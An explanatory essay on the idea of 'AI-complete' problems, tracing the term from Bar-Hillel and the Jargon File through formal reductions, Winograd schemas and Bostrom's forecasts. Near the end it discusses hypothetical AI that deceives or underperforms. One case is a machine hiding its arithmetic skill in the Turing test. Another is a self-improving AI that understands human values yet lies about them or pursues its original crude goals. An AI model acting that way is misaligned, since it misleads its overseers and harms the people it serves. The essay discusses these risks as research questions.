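# AI-complete problems and the idea of a task that requires general intelligence

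## What does "AI-complete" mean, and where does the term come from?

Researchers call a problem "AI-complete" when they think solving it would take human-level general intelligence, meaning one system able to do the whole range of intellectual tasks people can do. "AI-hard" informally means the same thing. The usual examples look like single skills, such as seeing or understanding language.

Translating a novel is a clear example of an AI-complete task. In *Can Translation Be Mechanized?*, Yehoshua Bar-Hillel (1954) began by saying that a human translator needs to know both languages, one of them at or near native level, and should preferably have lived among speakers of the other. The translator also needs experience, some imagination and creative ability, and some knowledge of the author's life and the society in which the story takes place. Suppose a character refuses a second cup of tea.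 Whether this is polite or insulting may depend on the country, the decade and a quarrel forty pages earlier. The other language may force a choice between a warm phrase and a cold one, which the translator can't make with a dictionary. Since a novel can be about farming, adultery or naval gunnery, nobody can list in advance what its translator will have to know.

Bar-Hillel, a logician then working on machine translation at MIT, guessed that machines as complex as a human being were probably millennia away, and he set aside the translation of novels. He thought scientific papers were different because scientists write so that readers need to know very little about the author. He believed that even a good translation of a paper would not need "the full capacities of human brain power". "Translation" is therefore too loose a name for a task that might be AI-complete, since much depends on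 which texts are translated and how good the result has to be.

### The mathematics behind the name

The "complete" in the name comes from computational complexity theory, the branch of computer science that studies how fast the work of solving a problem grows with the problem's size. A central concept in the field is NP, the class of yes-or-no problems for which every "yes" answer has a proof that a computer can check quickly. "Quickly" here means in polynomial time, where the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length *n*, such as *n*² or *n*³.

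One example is deciding whether three colours are enough to colour a map so that no two neighbouring regions match. Anyone can check a finished colouring border by border, but finding one is harder. A map with 50 regions has 3⁵⁰ possible colourings, about 7 × 10²³, far too many to try one at a time.

A reduction is a fast method for turning any instance of one problem into an instance of another, so that solving the second solves the first. Map colouring reduces to satisfiability, which asks whether a set of statements can be assigned true and false so that every logical condition in a list holds. Each region gets three statements, that it is red, that it is green and that it is blue, and a condition that at least one of them is true. Each border gets a condition for every colour, that the two neighbours do not both have that colour. All the conditions can hold together exactly when the map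 has a three-colouring. Writing them out takes little time, so a fast method for satisfiability would also give a fast method for map colouring.

A problem is NP-complete if it belongs to NP and every other problem in NP reduces to it. Stephen Cook proved in 1971 that satisfiability is NP-complete, and a year later Richard Karp published a list of 21 such problems. To see why one fast method would be enough for all of NP, suppose somebody can solve an NP-complete problem B in at most *m*ᵇ steps on inputs of length *m*. Take any other problem A in NP, with a reduction from A to B that needs at most *n*ᵃ steps. In that time the reduction can write at most *n*ᵃ symbols, so the method for B finishes in at most (*n*ᵃ)ᵇ = *n*ᵃᵇ further steps. The total, *n*ᵃ + *n*ᵃᵇ, is still polynomial. (A problem is "NP-hard" if everything in NP reduces to it, whether or not it belongs to NP itself.)

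These theorems establish that if one NP-complete problem can be solved quickly, all of them can, but they do not prove that any of them is hard. Computer scientists believe they are hard because many people have long tried and failed to find a fast method for even one.

The term "AI-complete" borrows from complexity theory the idea of a group of problems so closely related that solving one would make it possible to solve the rest. When the term came into use, nobody had defined a class of AI problems or written down a reduction from vision to conversation. Formal definitions came about twenty years later.

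### From laboratory slang to an encyclopedia

One of the earliest known uses of the term is in Erik Mueller's dissertation, which he finished at the University of California, Los Angeles, in March 1987. Mueller had built a program, DAYDREAMER, that generated imagined scenarios from remembered episodes, personal goals and simulated emotions. He called daydreaming "but one more AI-complete problem" and explained that if we could solve any one problem in AI, we could solve all the others. The words "one more" suggest that he expected some readers to know the term already. Taken literally, his explanation is too strong. Programs could already do symbolic integration, which had once counted as an AI problem, but this had not led to solutions for all the other problems in the field.

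The credit to Fanya Montalvo comes from a 1988 paper on the uses of AI in foreign policy by John Mallery, a political scientist at MIT. Mallery was reviewing programs that analysed political texts by counting words. They could show which values a text dwelt on, but not whether the speaker was for or against them. The Connection Machine, a computer with 64,000 processors, had recently searched 200 megabytes of text in 200 milliseconds, but Mallery argued that such speed would not solve this problem because the programs did not represent what the sentences meant. He wrote that computer understanding of natural language was AI-complete, so its full solution "may be quite distant". In a footnote, he explained that the term, "first coined by Fanya S. Montalvo", means that a problem is as difficult as "making computers as intelligent as people".

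Later accounts usually cite Mallery's footnote, though he gave no date or publication for the coinage. He was at least well placed to know who coined the term. Montalvo, a computer scientist born in Mexico, earned her doctorate at the University of Massachusetts Amherst in 1976 for work on a neural model of perceptual adaptation. In the 1980s she worked at MIT on getting computers to understand diagrams.

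By 1991 the term was established slang. The March 1991 version of the Jargon File, a dictionary of hacker usage that Eric Raymond edited, traces it to MIT and Stanford and names no individual. According to that entry, solving an AI-complete problem "presupposes" a solution to the "strong AI problem", the synthesis of a human-level intelligence, and is "in other words, just too hard". The entry's two examples are a system that can see as well as a human and a system that can understand and speak a language as well as a human. Both "may appear to be modular", but all attempts "so far (1991)" had failed because of the amount of context and intelligence they seemed to require. The 2003 version changes the year to "(2003)" and leaves the rest of the sentence the same. This is weak evidence about the state of the field, since nobody retests the claims in a humorous dictionary, but it does show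 how settled the opinion was among the people who used the term.

Stuart Shapiro, a computer scientist at the University at Buffalo, used the term in a more formal setting in 1992, in the second edition of the *Encyclopedia of Artificial Intelligence*, which he edited. His own article has a section on AI-complete tasks. He applied the label to four broad areas of research: natural language, problem solving and search, knowledge representation and reasoning, and vision. On his account, solving any of these is equivalent to producing a generally intelligent program. Researchers in vision and language could therefore see their work as different approaches to the same problem.

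### Why the idea suited the 1980s

Expert systems were the commercial hope of the decade. These programs stored a specialist's knowledge as if-then rules and drew conclusions from them, which could work well within a narrow domain. Anderson and Thorson's 1982 simulation of decisions by the Saudi Arabian government, for instance, had 109 rules in its decision component and a vocabulary of 23 nouns, 19 verbs and 17 actors. It could not interpret nouns outside that vocabulary.

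Story-understanding programs had the same problem. Roger Schank and Robert Abelson at Yale gave theirs "scripts", stored outlines of familiar situations. The restaurant script included steps such as sitting down, reading the menu and ordering, and a program could use it to fill in what a story about a meal left unsaid. But if the diner walks out because the waiter is an old creditor, the program also needs knowledge of debt and embarrassment, which no restaurant script contains.

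These programs also could not detect when a case fell outside their domain. A human expert tends to notice that a case is odd, but an expert system applied its rules regardless. Engineers who tried to widen a system found that it needed ordinary knowledge of the world, whether it had been built for medicine, military intelligence or newspaper stories. Many separate failures seemed to have one cause, which probably did more than the mathematics to make "AI-complete" persuasive. In 1984 Douglas Lenat responded by starting Cyc, a project to write down common-sense knowledge by hand.

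### The box in the pen

The idea is older than the term "AI-complete". In *A Demonstration of the Nonfeasibility of Fully Automatic High Quality Translation*, Bar-Hillel (1960) based his argument on a children's story in which Little John looks for his toy box and finally finds it: "The box was in the pen." A pen may be a writing tool or an enclosure for small children. Every competent reader immediately picks the enclosure, because readers know roughly how big toy boxes, playpens and writing pens are. Bar-Hillel claimed that "no existing or imaginable program" would let a computer do the same. He noted that the difficulty arises before translation itself, in deciding what the word means, a task computational linguists call word-sense disambiguation.

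Bar-Hillel was responding to Warren Weaver, whose 1949 memorandum helped to start research on machine translation. Weaver argued that a program could settle the meaning of an ambiguous word by looking at enough of the words on either side. Bar-Hillel replied that this works for intelligent readers, for whom the author wrote the text. The story about John gives no measurements, and a longer extract would help only if it included some. Lists of related words would not solve the problem either. A program that takes "inkstand" as a sign that "pen" means a writing tool gets "The pen was in the inkstand" right but "The inkstand was in the pen" wrong.

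Colleagues suggested giving the machine the missing knowledge. Bar-Hillel answered that this would take a "universal encyclopedia", an idea he dismissed as "utterly chimerical". He argued that someone who knows that a room contains exactly eight chairs also knows that it contains more than five, fewer than nine, fewer than ten, and so on without end. People infer these facts when they need them instead of storing them all, so a machine would need the ability to infer as well as a store of facts. He knew of no serious proposal for building a machine that did this as people do.

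The argument supports a weaker conclusion than the one in the title. The example strongly supports the view that good translation needs knowledge of the world and the ability to reason with it, but the claim that machines could not have these things was a judgement about research in 1960. The Jargon File entry has the same gap, since it also moves from the failure of every attempt so far to the conclusion that the problems are "just too hard".

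Bar-Hillel also gave a reason to distrust partial success, which he called the "80% fallacy", a phrase he borrowed. He thought the last choices in a translation would take many times the effort of all the earlier ones, even when most of the work seemed done. For example, if a program cuts the tens of thousands of possible English renderings of a twenty-word Russian sentence to about eighty, four words may still have three candidate meanings each (3⁴ = 81). He advised keeping a human editor in the process and no longer waiting for the fully automatic system.

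### Two claims under one label

Writers have since applied the label widely. Nancy Ide and Jean Véronis repeated it for word-sense disambiguation in a 1998 survey. Others have used it for machine translation, object recognition, driving a car, and Bongard problems, which are puzzles in which the solver must find the rule that separates one set of drawings from another. The *AI-complete* page on LessWrong, a forum that has hosted much of the discussion of AI risk, adds graceful degradation, the ability of a system to keep working tolerably when something goes wrong. The page also notes that people mostly use the term informally, to convey how hard a problem is.

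That loose usage covers two claims. The difficulty claim is that nobody will solve the task before human-level general intelligence exists. The conversion claim is that people could turn a system that solves the task into a generally intelligent one with little further work.

The early texts differ over whether they support the claim about difficulty or the one about conversion. Mallery's point was about difficulty when he called the solution distant, and the Jargon File definition is most naturally read the same way. Mueller's explanation is about conversion, where solving one problem leads to solving the others. Shapiro's word "equivalent" covers both. The headline of Nick Stockton's 2017 *Wired* article on peer review is purely a conversion claim, that if AI can fix peer review, it can do anything.

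The difficulty claim can be true of a task even if the conversion claim is false. Suppose no program translates novels well until generally intelligent machines exist and write one that does. The difficulty claim then holds, but the program may be able to do nothing except translate. If the conversion claim is true, however, general intelligence takes only a little more work once somebody solves the task, so even if the difficulty claim is false, the task is solved only shortly before general intelligence is reached.

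People also use the two claims for different purposes. In 2003 Luis von Ahn and colleagues proposed using hard AI problems for computer security in CAPTCHAs, tests that ask website visitors to do something programs do badly, such as reading distorted letters. A CAPTCHA relies only on a weaker form of the difficulty claim, that programs cannot do the task yet. Treating success at a task as a sign that general intelligence is near requires the conversion claim, or something close to it.

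In complexity theory, the reductions between problems are proven, while the hardness of the problems is inferred from failures to solve them efficiently. The AI researchers who borrowed the term had many failures, which gave some support to the claim that their problems were hard, but they had no reductions to show that solving one problem would solve the others. Similarly, Bar-Hillel's example gives a reason to expect that a good translating machine will know how big a playpen is, but not that it could run a laboratory or plan a war.

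## Can anyone prove that a task is AI-complete?

Since 2003, several computer scientists have tried to supply the definitions and reductions that the term "AI-complete" lacked. Their arguments work best for problems that can include any question, such as the Turing test, in which a judge converses by text and must tell a machine from a person. Nobody has proved that a narrower task, such as translation, is AI-complete.

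### Hardness by agreement

The first attempt came from computer security. In *CAPTCHA* (2003), von Ahn, Blum and colleagues defined an AI problem as a triple (S, D, f). S is a set of instances, D is a probability distribution over how often each instance comes up, and f gives the right answer to each. For a website that shows visitors distorted words, S is the set of possible pictures, D describes how the site picks them, and f gives the word in each picture. Some fraction of people must be able to answer correctly with a probability above a chosen threshold δ. A program solves the problem if it answers correctly with probability at least δ within a time limit τ. The problem is hard if no current program does this and AI researchers agree that such a program is hard to find.

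Von Ahn and colleagues included an appeal to agreement in their mathematical definition, odd as that looks, because nobody can prove that every program must fail a test that people pass. On a mechanistic view, the human brain is itself a program that passes. Cryptographers at the time similarly assumed that nobody could factor 1024-bit numbers in a reasonable time, then proved that certain attacks would require doing so.

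The same paper contains a proven reduction between two AI tasks. In a game called MATCHA, the player sees two pictures and says whether the second is a distorted copy of the first. The harder task is to take a distorted picture and find the original in a collection of N pictures. A program that plays MATCHA well can help with this. Compare the distorted picture with every picture in the collection, then choose at random among the matches. If the program wins the game with probability η, this method finds the original with probability at least

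η / (1 + 2N(1 − η)).

For a search through 1,000 pictures, the guaranteed success rate is about 33% if the program wins 99.9% of its games, and less than 5% if it wins 99%. The search uses the program a thousand times, so a small error rate in the game can become a large one in the search.

A problem can stop being hard in this sense as programs improve. Von Ahn and colleagues reported that Greg Mori and Jitendra Malik had already written a program that passed one of the team's own distorted-word tests, which Yahoo! was using, about 80% of the time. Bongard problems, the picture puzzles that others have called AI-complete, had also looked like a good basis for a test, but by 2003 programs solved them more reliably than people did. This is tolerable in security because a website can switch to a new test, and the team warned readers not to inspect the definition "with a philosophical eye".

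### Counting the human's work

Shahaf and Amir (2007), in *Towards a theory of AI completeness*, include a person in their model of computation. Their human-assisted Turing machine is an idealised computer that can query a human. For each algorithm, they measure the human's work and the machine's work separately.

Suppose someone wants to rank 1,000 photographs by beauty. A person who compares every pair makes 499,500 judgements. A standard sorting program that chooses which pairs to show the person can work out the ranking from fewer than 9,000. In the simplest version of the model, the human answers instantly and correctly. In other versions, the human can take time, make mistakes with some probability, or do better for a reward.

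Shahaf and Amir wanted to measure AI progress across different problems, and a reduction in the human work needed is a sensible measure. It is less useful for deciding what a task requires. If the best known method still needs a person, that person may be contributing general intelligence or only a narrow skill that nobody has managed to program, such as judging which of two photographs is prettier.

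### The human oracle

Roman Yampolskiy, in *AI-Complete, AI-Hard, or AI-Easy* (2012), came closest to copying NP-completeness. He began with an oracle, an imagined black box that answers every instance of a given problem correctly. His "human oracle" takes in a string of text and returns another, and it can do anything that any human mind can do. It plays chess like the world champion and reads every language that anyone reads. He used it to define four terms:

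- An AI problem is one that the human oracle can solve.
- An AI-complete problem is an AI problem to which every AI problem reduces in polynomial time.
- An AI-hard problem is one to which some AI-complete problem reduces, whether or not the human oracle can solve it.
- An AI-easy problem is one that a computer could solve in polynomial time with the help of an oracle for some AI problem.

To prove that the Turing test is AI-complete, Yampolskiy first had to show that it is an AI problem. He thought this followed because the test requires human-like performance, which the oracle supplies by definition. He then had to reduce every AI problem to the test. Any AI problem has an input string and an output string, so the judge can ask the input as a question and expect the output as the reply. Copying a string is fast, so the reduction takes polynomial time.

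Other problems could then be shown to be AI-complete by reducing the Turing test to them, much as Karp's list followed from Cook's theorem. Someone with an oracle for question answering can pass the test by forwarding the judge's messages to it and returning its answers. Yampolskiy added that the questions must be able to include the earlier conversation. If they had to stand alone, he thought, machines such as IBM's Watson, which had done remarkably well against *Jeopardy!* quiz champions, could already solve the problem. Question answering can in turn be reduced to speech understanding, because text-to-speech software can read each written question aloud to an oracle that understands speech.

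Chess does not qualify because a chess position holds too little information to encode the judge's question. Each of the 64 squares is empty or holds one of 12 kinds of piece, so there are at most 13⁶⁴ arrangements. That is about 237 bits, or 30 characters of plain text.

Yampolskiy classified programming, or turning a description in ordinary language into working code, as AI-hard. One could pass the Turing test by asking a programming oracle, for each remark by the judge, for a program that replies as an average person would. But he could not show that the human oracle solves every programming task. His counterexample was writing a program that passes the Turing test, which nobody in 2012 was known to be able to do. The classification therefore depended partly on what programmers had achieved, and it could become outdated, just as the Yahoo! test stopped being hard.

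### Where the proof fails

The reduction to the Turing test has a flaw. The human oracle has the combined abilities of all human minds, while a machine passes the test by seeming like one person. In one of the specimen answers from *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (Turing, 1950), the player declines to write a sonnet, saying it never could write poetry. Asked to add 34957 and 70764, it pauses for about 30 seconds and gives 105621 instead of the correct 105721. If the judge's question encodes a problem that only one living mathematician can solve, the machine can reply "I don't know," as a person might, and pass without solving the problem.

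Trazzi and Yampolskiy (2018) restated the proof in *Building Safer AGI by introducing Artificial Stupidity*. But they also undercut it by correctly explaining that a machine taking the test would give a wrong answer, or say that it could not do the sum, to hide its superhuman arithmetic.

One repair is to have the judge demand the answer that the best human expert would give. The reduction then works, but the test has become "answer any question that any human can answer", which is close to the definition of general intelligence. Similarly, in complexity theory, it is easy to prove that one artificial problem is NP-complete because the problem is more or less the definition of NP. The problem is to decide whether any proof will make a given checking program accept within a given number of steps. Cook's theorem was informative because it proved that satisfiability, which looks nothing like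 the definition, is also NP-complete.

Yampolskiy's other reductions stay fairly close to the starting point. Question answering already covers every question. Speech understanding qualifies only if "understanding" includes answering what is heard, because an oracle that only transcribed speech, even perfectly, would return the judge's question without an answer.

A reduction also needs the right answer on every instance it produces, whereas researchers score real systems by their average on a sample. A program that correctly translates 99% of the sentences in a sample of news articles may do much worse on strange sentences built to extract an answer. Even if its accuracy stays at 99%, a method that needs 100 correct answers will get all of them only 37% of the time, assuming the errors are independent.

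The same gap undermined a proof of the opposite kind. In 2024 Iris van Rooij and colleagues claimed to have proved that creating human-like intelligence by learning from data is computationally intractable. Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, replied that their proof concerned arbitrary data, while human behaviour is highly structured. The mathematics stays the same if "AGI" is replaced with "recognising the images in ImageNet" (a large collection of labelled photographs), yet programs had learned to do that by 2012. Guerzhoy compared the error to calling one particular satisfiability puzzle intractable because satisfiability in general is NP-complete. A fast method exists for puzzles in which every condition involves only two statements. The oldest definition, by von Ahn and colleagues, handles this point best because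 it makes the distribution D part of the problem.

### A reduction by hand

A small common-sense problem can be reduced to translation. Take the sentence "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too big." The grammar doesn't determine what "it" refers to, but readers can tell because they know that large things don't fit into small ones. In French, *trophée* is masculine and *valise* is feminine, so a translator has to choose between "il", which means the trophy is too big, and "elle", which means the suitcase is too big.

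Somebody who has a translation program but no common-sense program can now find out which object is too big. They translate the sentence, check whether the pronoun is "il" or "elle", and report the noun whose gender matches. If they change "big" to "small" and translate again, the answer should switch. A program that always writes "il" gets one of the two right by luck, so both versions should be tested.

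Researchers call such a pair a Winograd schema, after Terry Winograd. His 1970 thesis included a sentence about councilmen who refuse women a permit because "they" fear violence, or because "they" advocate it. He pointed out that a French translation needs "ils" for the councilmen in the first case and "elles" for the women in the second. In *Winograd Schemas and Machine Translation*, Davis (2016) found that 33 of a collection of 144 schemas could plausibly become French tests of this form. He noted that the method works whenever one language requires a distinction that another leaves out. For example, the German "ihre Mutter" can mean "her mother" or "their mother". Suppose Marie finds five abandoned kittens in the cellar. If "ihre Mutter" is dead in the next sentence, she is the kittens' mother, but if she is displeased, she is probably Marie's.

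A translator can sometimes avoid the choice, because Spanish and Italian often drop the pronoun, and two nouns of the same gender take the same pronoun. In July 2016, Davis found that Google, Bing and Yandex got even a simpler case wrong. All three translated "The girls sang a song and they danced" with the masculine "ils", although the only people in the sentence were girls. A year later, Google Research's *Transformer* presented a new kind of translation model that chose the right French pronoun in a pair of sentences about an animal and a street. But according to *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (2022), Emelin and Sennrich found in 2021 that translation systems still handled such schemas badly.

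The reduction does show that a perfect translator would have to correctly answer any common-sense question that the translation of a pronoun can depend on. This supports Bar-Hillel's view that good translation needs knowledge of the world. But it does not show that a perfect translator could prove theorems. The correct French translation of "Prove that there are infinitely many prime numbers" is the same instruction in French, not a proof. Reducing theorem proving to translation would require a sentence whose faithful translation contains a proof that the original lacks.

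Pronouns don't provide a proof either. A sentence could use "it" to refer to one noun if an unproved conjecture is true and to another if the conjecture is false. A competent human translator would not know which pronoun to choose, so neither would count as the correct translation. The method can therefore extract only what a good reader would have understood anyway.

### Predicting text

Text prediction looks like a stronger candidate, because a text can contain any question. In *The Future of AI*, Matt Mahoney, who works on data compression, recalls proposing in 1999 that a machine needs only text prediction to pass the Turing test. He set out the argument in *Rationale for a Large Text Compression Benchmark*, last updated in 2009.

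Suppose a machine can compute, for every string of text *s*, the probability P(*s*) that a person would produce it. Let *q* be the conversation so far, ending with the judge's question, and let *a* be a possible answer. The probability that a person would give this answer is

P(*a* | *q*) = P(*qa*) / P(*q*),

where *qa* is the conversation with the answer added. The machine picks its answer at random according to these probabilities. If people would say "yes" 70% of the time at that point, so does the machine, and the judge has nothing to go on. Mahoney first assumed that the judge and the human contestant share the same distribution P. He then argued that dropping this assumption helps the machine, because judges expect people to differ from one another.

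The argument is convincing for a perfect predictor of human text, but it shows only that the predictor would pass the Turing test. Such a predictor would also predict human mistakes. Asked to add 34957 to 70764, it would sometimes answer 105621, as the respondent does in Turing's "Computing Machinery and Intelligence", although the correct sum is 105721.

Real predictors are imperfect, and researchers usually score them by the average number of bits they need per character. An ideal code uses log₂(1/P) bits for a text with probability P, so better prediction means a smaller compressed file. In 1950 Claude Shannon had people guess successive letters and estimated that written English contains between 0.6 and 1.3 bits per character. In 2007 Alexander Ratushnyak compressed 100 million bytes of Wikipedia to 1.319 bits per character. *Text Compressor 1% Away From AI Threshold*, Baldrson's post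 on the news site Slashdot, claimed that compression was now within 1% of the threshold for artificial intelligence, although Ratushnyak's program was still only a file compressor.

A model can predict text well on average and still lack an ability. Suppose a 1,000-character passage ends with the answer to a sum, and a model predicts everything as well as possible except the last digit, where it gives all ten digits the same probability. This adds log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits, to its total error, which is 0.0033 bits per character. If English contains about one bit per character, the model is within half a percent of perfect even though it cannot add. The problem is greater in the Turing test because the judge chooses the questions. A suspicious judge will ask strange ones, and strange conversations are so rare in ordinary text that a model can be badly wrong about them with little effect on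 its average.

Liu (2024), in *Predicting AGI by the Turing Test*, extends the argument to imperfect models by equating lower prediction error with longer survival in the test. Suppose a model needs 0.01 more bits per character than a perfect one. An ideal judge, who knows both sets of probabilities, then gains on average 0.01 bits of evidence from each character that a human writes. After about 1,000 characters the judge has 10 bits, enough to turn even odds into roughly 1,000 to 1. This calculation estimates how long the machine can pass for a person, but not which tasks it could do. Mahoney likewise wrote that nobody knew whether his benchmark would lead to AI, and that building a language model was different from building one that is useful for a particular purpose.

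### Knowledge without an interface

Michael Nielsen, a physicist who has written widely on machine learning, doubts that any narrow task is AI-complete. In *What if we had oracles for common machine learning problems?*, rough notes on his site Cognitive Medium, he asks what else people could do with perfect solutions to familiar problems, and the answer is often not much. A perfect image classifier can identify a dog in a photograph without marking the dog's outline. Software that marks objects in still pictures may lose track of them between video frames.

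Nielsen agrees that a superb translation of a novel would take enormous understanding. But he imagines a system that translates difficult mathematics books perfectly, and grants for the sake of argument that it understands the mathematics deeply. Its users still can't ask it questions, and it can't prove theorems or invent new definitions. The system may contain all the knowledge, but the only way to use that knowledge is to translate. Nielsen sums this up as "interface matters". This also explains why the Turing test was so much easier to handle than translation, since the test's interface accepts any question.

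His objection is strongest against anyone who hopes to use the finished translator as a black box. Timothy Chow (2007), in *AI-completeness*, a message to a mailing list on the foundations of mathematics, had suggested a looser definition, under which a problem is AI-complete if the methods used to build a system that solves it can also produce a system for any other problem that requires intelligence. Noughts and crosses does not qualify, because the methods for solving it don't show how to do original mathematics. Chow expected the same of Go, although the Go programs of 2007 were "hopelessly bad". Translation could qualify even if no translator ever proved a theorem, provided that the same methods also produced a theorem prover.

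Whether methods carry over from one task to another is an engineering question that a reduction on paper can't settle. Nielsen allows that further training might make it much easier to get from translating mathematics to doing it, but researchers would have to show this separately for each new task.

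## What did Bostrom and other writers on AI risk infer from the idea?

Writers on AI risk used the idea mainly to predict the order in which abilities would arrive. The philosopher Nick Bostrom inferred that if understanding language is AI-complete, a machine that understands language won't arrive long before one that can do everything else. This order also matters for safety, because a machine that can't understand language until that late stage can't help people explain what they want from it any earlier.

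### A very short step

In the first chapter of *Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2014) wrote that common sense and language understanding had proved difficult for AI. People by then often thought that "fully human-level performance" on them was an "AI-complete" problem, meaning that it was about as difficult as achieving general intelligence. Bostrom inferred that anyone who created an AI that understood language as well as a human adult would, in all likelihood, already have an AI that could do everything else human intelligence can do, or would be "but a very short step" from one.

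Bostrom introduced this prediction with "in other words", but it doesn't follow from equal difficulty, because solving one problem may bring somebody no closer to solving another that is equally hard. The possibility that general AI already exists by the time somebody solves language comes from the difficulty claim, while the possibility that it is a short step away comes from the conversion claim. Bostrom was reporting a common opinion, and he gave no argument for either claim in the main text of the chapter.

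To see what the prediction means for forecasting, let L be the date when a machine first understands language as well as an adult, and G the date when a machine first has human-level general intelligence. L can't be later than G, because a machine that can do the whole range of human intellectual tasks can understand language. Bostrom's prediction adds that G comes at most some short time *s* after L:

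L ≤ G ≤ L + *s*.

A forecaster can then judge how near general intelligence is by watching research on language, though success there would give only *s* of warning. Bostrom thought the next stage, from general intelligence to superintelligence, might also be quick. Experts in the surveys he collected gave a combined estimate of a 50% chance that by 2040 machines could do most human professions at least as well as a typical person. They gave a 75% chance that superintelligence would follow within 30 years, and Bostrom thought a fast transition more likely than they did.

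The prediction applies only to software that understands language as well as an adult. Bostrom knew that weaker language software was already useful. Machine translation was good enough for many purposes, Apple's Siri answered simple questions, and he had drafted fragments of the book with a speech recognition program. But he proposed no test for when a system had reached the level of an adult, so people could disagree about whether a given system counted as the warning.

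### The precedent of chess

A few pages earlier, Bostrom had described chess as a task that people once regarded in much the same way. He quoted experts of the late 1950s who thought that anyone who built a successful chess machine would seem to have "penetrated to the core of human intellectual endeavor". He called it "perhaps not unreasonable" to have supposed that grandmaster chess needs a high degree of general intelligence, since a great player seems to learn abstract concepts, plan flexibly and maybe even model the opponent's thinking. Yet programmers built chess engines around a special-purpose algorithm, which became very strong on the fast processors of the late twentieth century. In 1997 Deep Blue, a program that could only play chess, beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov. He claimed to have seen glimpses of true intelligence and creativity in some of its moves.

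Both claims had therefore failed for chess. Programmers solved it long before anyone had general intelligence, and nobody could turn the solution into a general system. Bostrom and Yudkowsky, in a joint essay on the ethics of AI, identified generality as what such programs lacked. (Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, or MIRI, which studies the risks of advanced AI.)

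In *Superintelligence*, however, Bostrom drew a different lesson from chess. Right after the passage on language, he speculated that general reasoning, or some key ability involved in programming, might also need only a surprisingly simple algorithm. He compared this to astronomy before Copernicus, when astronomers improved their predictions for centuries by adding complications to a system that a simpler one later replaced. He did not consider that language, like chess, might be solved by a method that does not bring its builders close to general intelligence. The experts of the 1950s had reasoned from what people seem to do when they play chess well, and much of the case that language requires general intelligence rested on the same kind of reasoning.

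There were some reasons to treat language differently from chess. Researchers had worked on both for about as long, with much less success on language. Bostrom quoted the computer scientist Donald Knuth, who was struck that AI could do most of what requires "thinking" but little of what people and animals do without thinking. Language can also express any question, while a chess position, as Yampolskiy's argument implied, can encode only a few words. This makes the conversion claim more plausible for language than for chess. But the claim is about what people could ask of a perfect system, and chess had shown that this may reveal little about the methods programmers will find.

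### Objections from the reading group

In September 2014, users of the forum LessWrong began reading Bostrom's *Superintelligence* together. Katja Grace (2014), in *Superintelligence Reading Group*, summarised the first chapter and asked whether common sense and language understanding really are AI-complete, and why. One reader, who was looking for the weakest argument in each chapter, chose "taking the notion of ai completeness actually being a thing for granted" for this one. The reader posted the answer in a simple letter cipher, apparently so that others could look for themselves.

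A commenter called devi gave the fullest objection. Devi wrote that borrowing "reduction" from complexity theory makes the idea sound technical, but that nobody had described how to use an AI with perfect language understanding to produce one that proves theorems or does philosophy. The usual argument was that language and general AI are both very hard, so they must be the same problem. Devi saw no reason given to think that solving one would make the other easy, and added that people could be badly wrong about what is hard.

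devi went on to draw roughly the distinction between the difficulty claim and the conversion claim, and applied it to translation. devi did not expect perfect machine translation before general AI, but doubted that anyone could build a general AI out of a perfect translator. The distinction also has a practical use, since a problem that converts easily would make a good test case for people trying to build general AI.

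As a possible reduction, devi suggested teaching the machine in ordinary language, as people teach a child. Whether this would work depends on what "understanding" means. An adult who understands English perfectly may still need years of study to prove theorems, so the method works only if the machine can learn from what people tell it. Nielsen's imagined translator of mathematics books gives its users no way to teach it.

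Another reader replied that language is involved in all aspects of human thought, so nobody could build a machine that had one without the other. The same reader made an exception for translation, because programs might one day translate perfectly by finding patterns in a huge collection of texts, without understanding them. A third reader thought that "true" language understanding is AI-complete "in a rather trivial sense", since matching a competent speaker takes most of a competent human's other abilities. That is probably right, but it makes the forecast much less useful. Suppose a program converses fluently, explains jokes and follows instructions, but can't learn a new job. By this definition, the program doesn't truly understand language. No program could do so before it had general intelligence, so watching for language understanding is the same as watching for general intelligence.

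Grace also asked whether success at board games shows anything about automating other tasks, such as AI research. One reader answered with a story about two children playing checkers with pebbles in the street. When they run out of white pebbles, they remove a column from the board. When the boy keeps winning, he changes the rules to give the girl an advantage. A checkers program does none of this, because people invented the game, turned its rules into code and worked out how to evaluate a position. On this account, the general intelligence in computer chess belonged to the programmers. That would explain why the finished program was no help with anything else, and it raises the question of how much of a language system's competence its builders would have to supply.

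Some researchers treated AI-completeness as a goal. In 2015 Jason Weston and colleagues at Facebook AI Research published "Towards AI-Complete Question Answering". The paper presented 20 kinds of toy question, each meant to test one skill, such as counting, simple deduction or combining two facts to work out where someone is. They regarded these skills as prerequisites for a system that could converse with people, so passing every test would not show that a system was AI-complete.

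### Understanding that comes too late

For people worried about AI risk, the order mattered because somebody has to give a machine its goals. They often imagined programmers writing a utility function, a rule that scores how good each outcome is, and a powerful machine maximising that score. Yudkowsky's essay "The Hidden Complexity of Wishes" illustrates the danger. Someone whose mother is trapped in a building wishes for her to be further from its centre, and a genie throws her out. The wisher also wanted her alive and unhurt, and many other things that nobody would think to list.

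A machine that understood English could fill in what the wish leaves out, but only if it existed while the programmers were still choosing the goal. If understanding language is AI-complete, no such machine would exist by then, because the first one able to understand the wish properly would be generally intelligent or nearly so. That machine might already be pursuing whatever crude goal its programmers had managed to write down.

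Rob Bensinger, who worked at MIRI, described this problem in a 2013 essay, "The genie knows, but doesn't care", which Matthew Barnett (2023) quotes in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*. Bensinger imagines a "seed", an early program that improves itself until it is superintelligent. Its programmers want to instruct it to drop its first values and become friendly once it is intelligent enough to know what "friendly" means. But they have to write that instruction in code before the machine understands the word. Later the machine will understand it perfectly, but will still act on the values it started with.

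Barnett argued that language models had changed this situation. GPT-4, which OpenAI had released that March, usually did what its users meant and gave reasonable answers to ethical questions. His argument concerned what MIRI's researchers called the value identification problem, the task of producing a function that can distinguish good outcomes from bad ones. He did not claim that GPT-4 cared about human values, or that the researchers had expected a superintelligence to misunderstand those values. An AI that understands human values might still lie about them or stay silent, but GPT-4 gave its judgements openly when asked, almost as well as an average person would, so programmers might soon be able to use a similar model as that function.

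Barnett cited a 2017 talk by Nate Soares, another MIRI researcher, to show that MIRI had presented specification as a serious difficulty of its own. Soares used the scene in *Fantasia* in which Mickey Mouse tells a broom to fill a cauldron and the broom floods the room. He called the scene "pretty realistic" as a fictional depiction of AI, and said the first problem was that Mickey's objective left out other things Mickey cared about.

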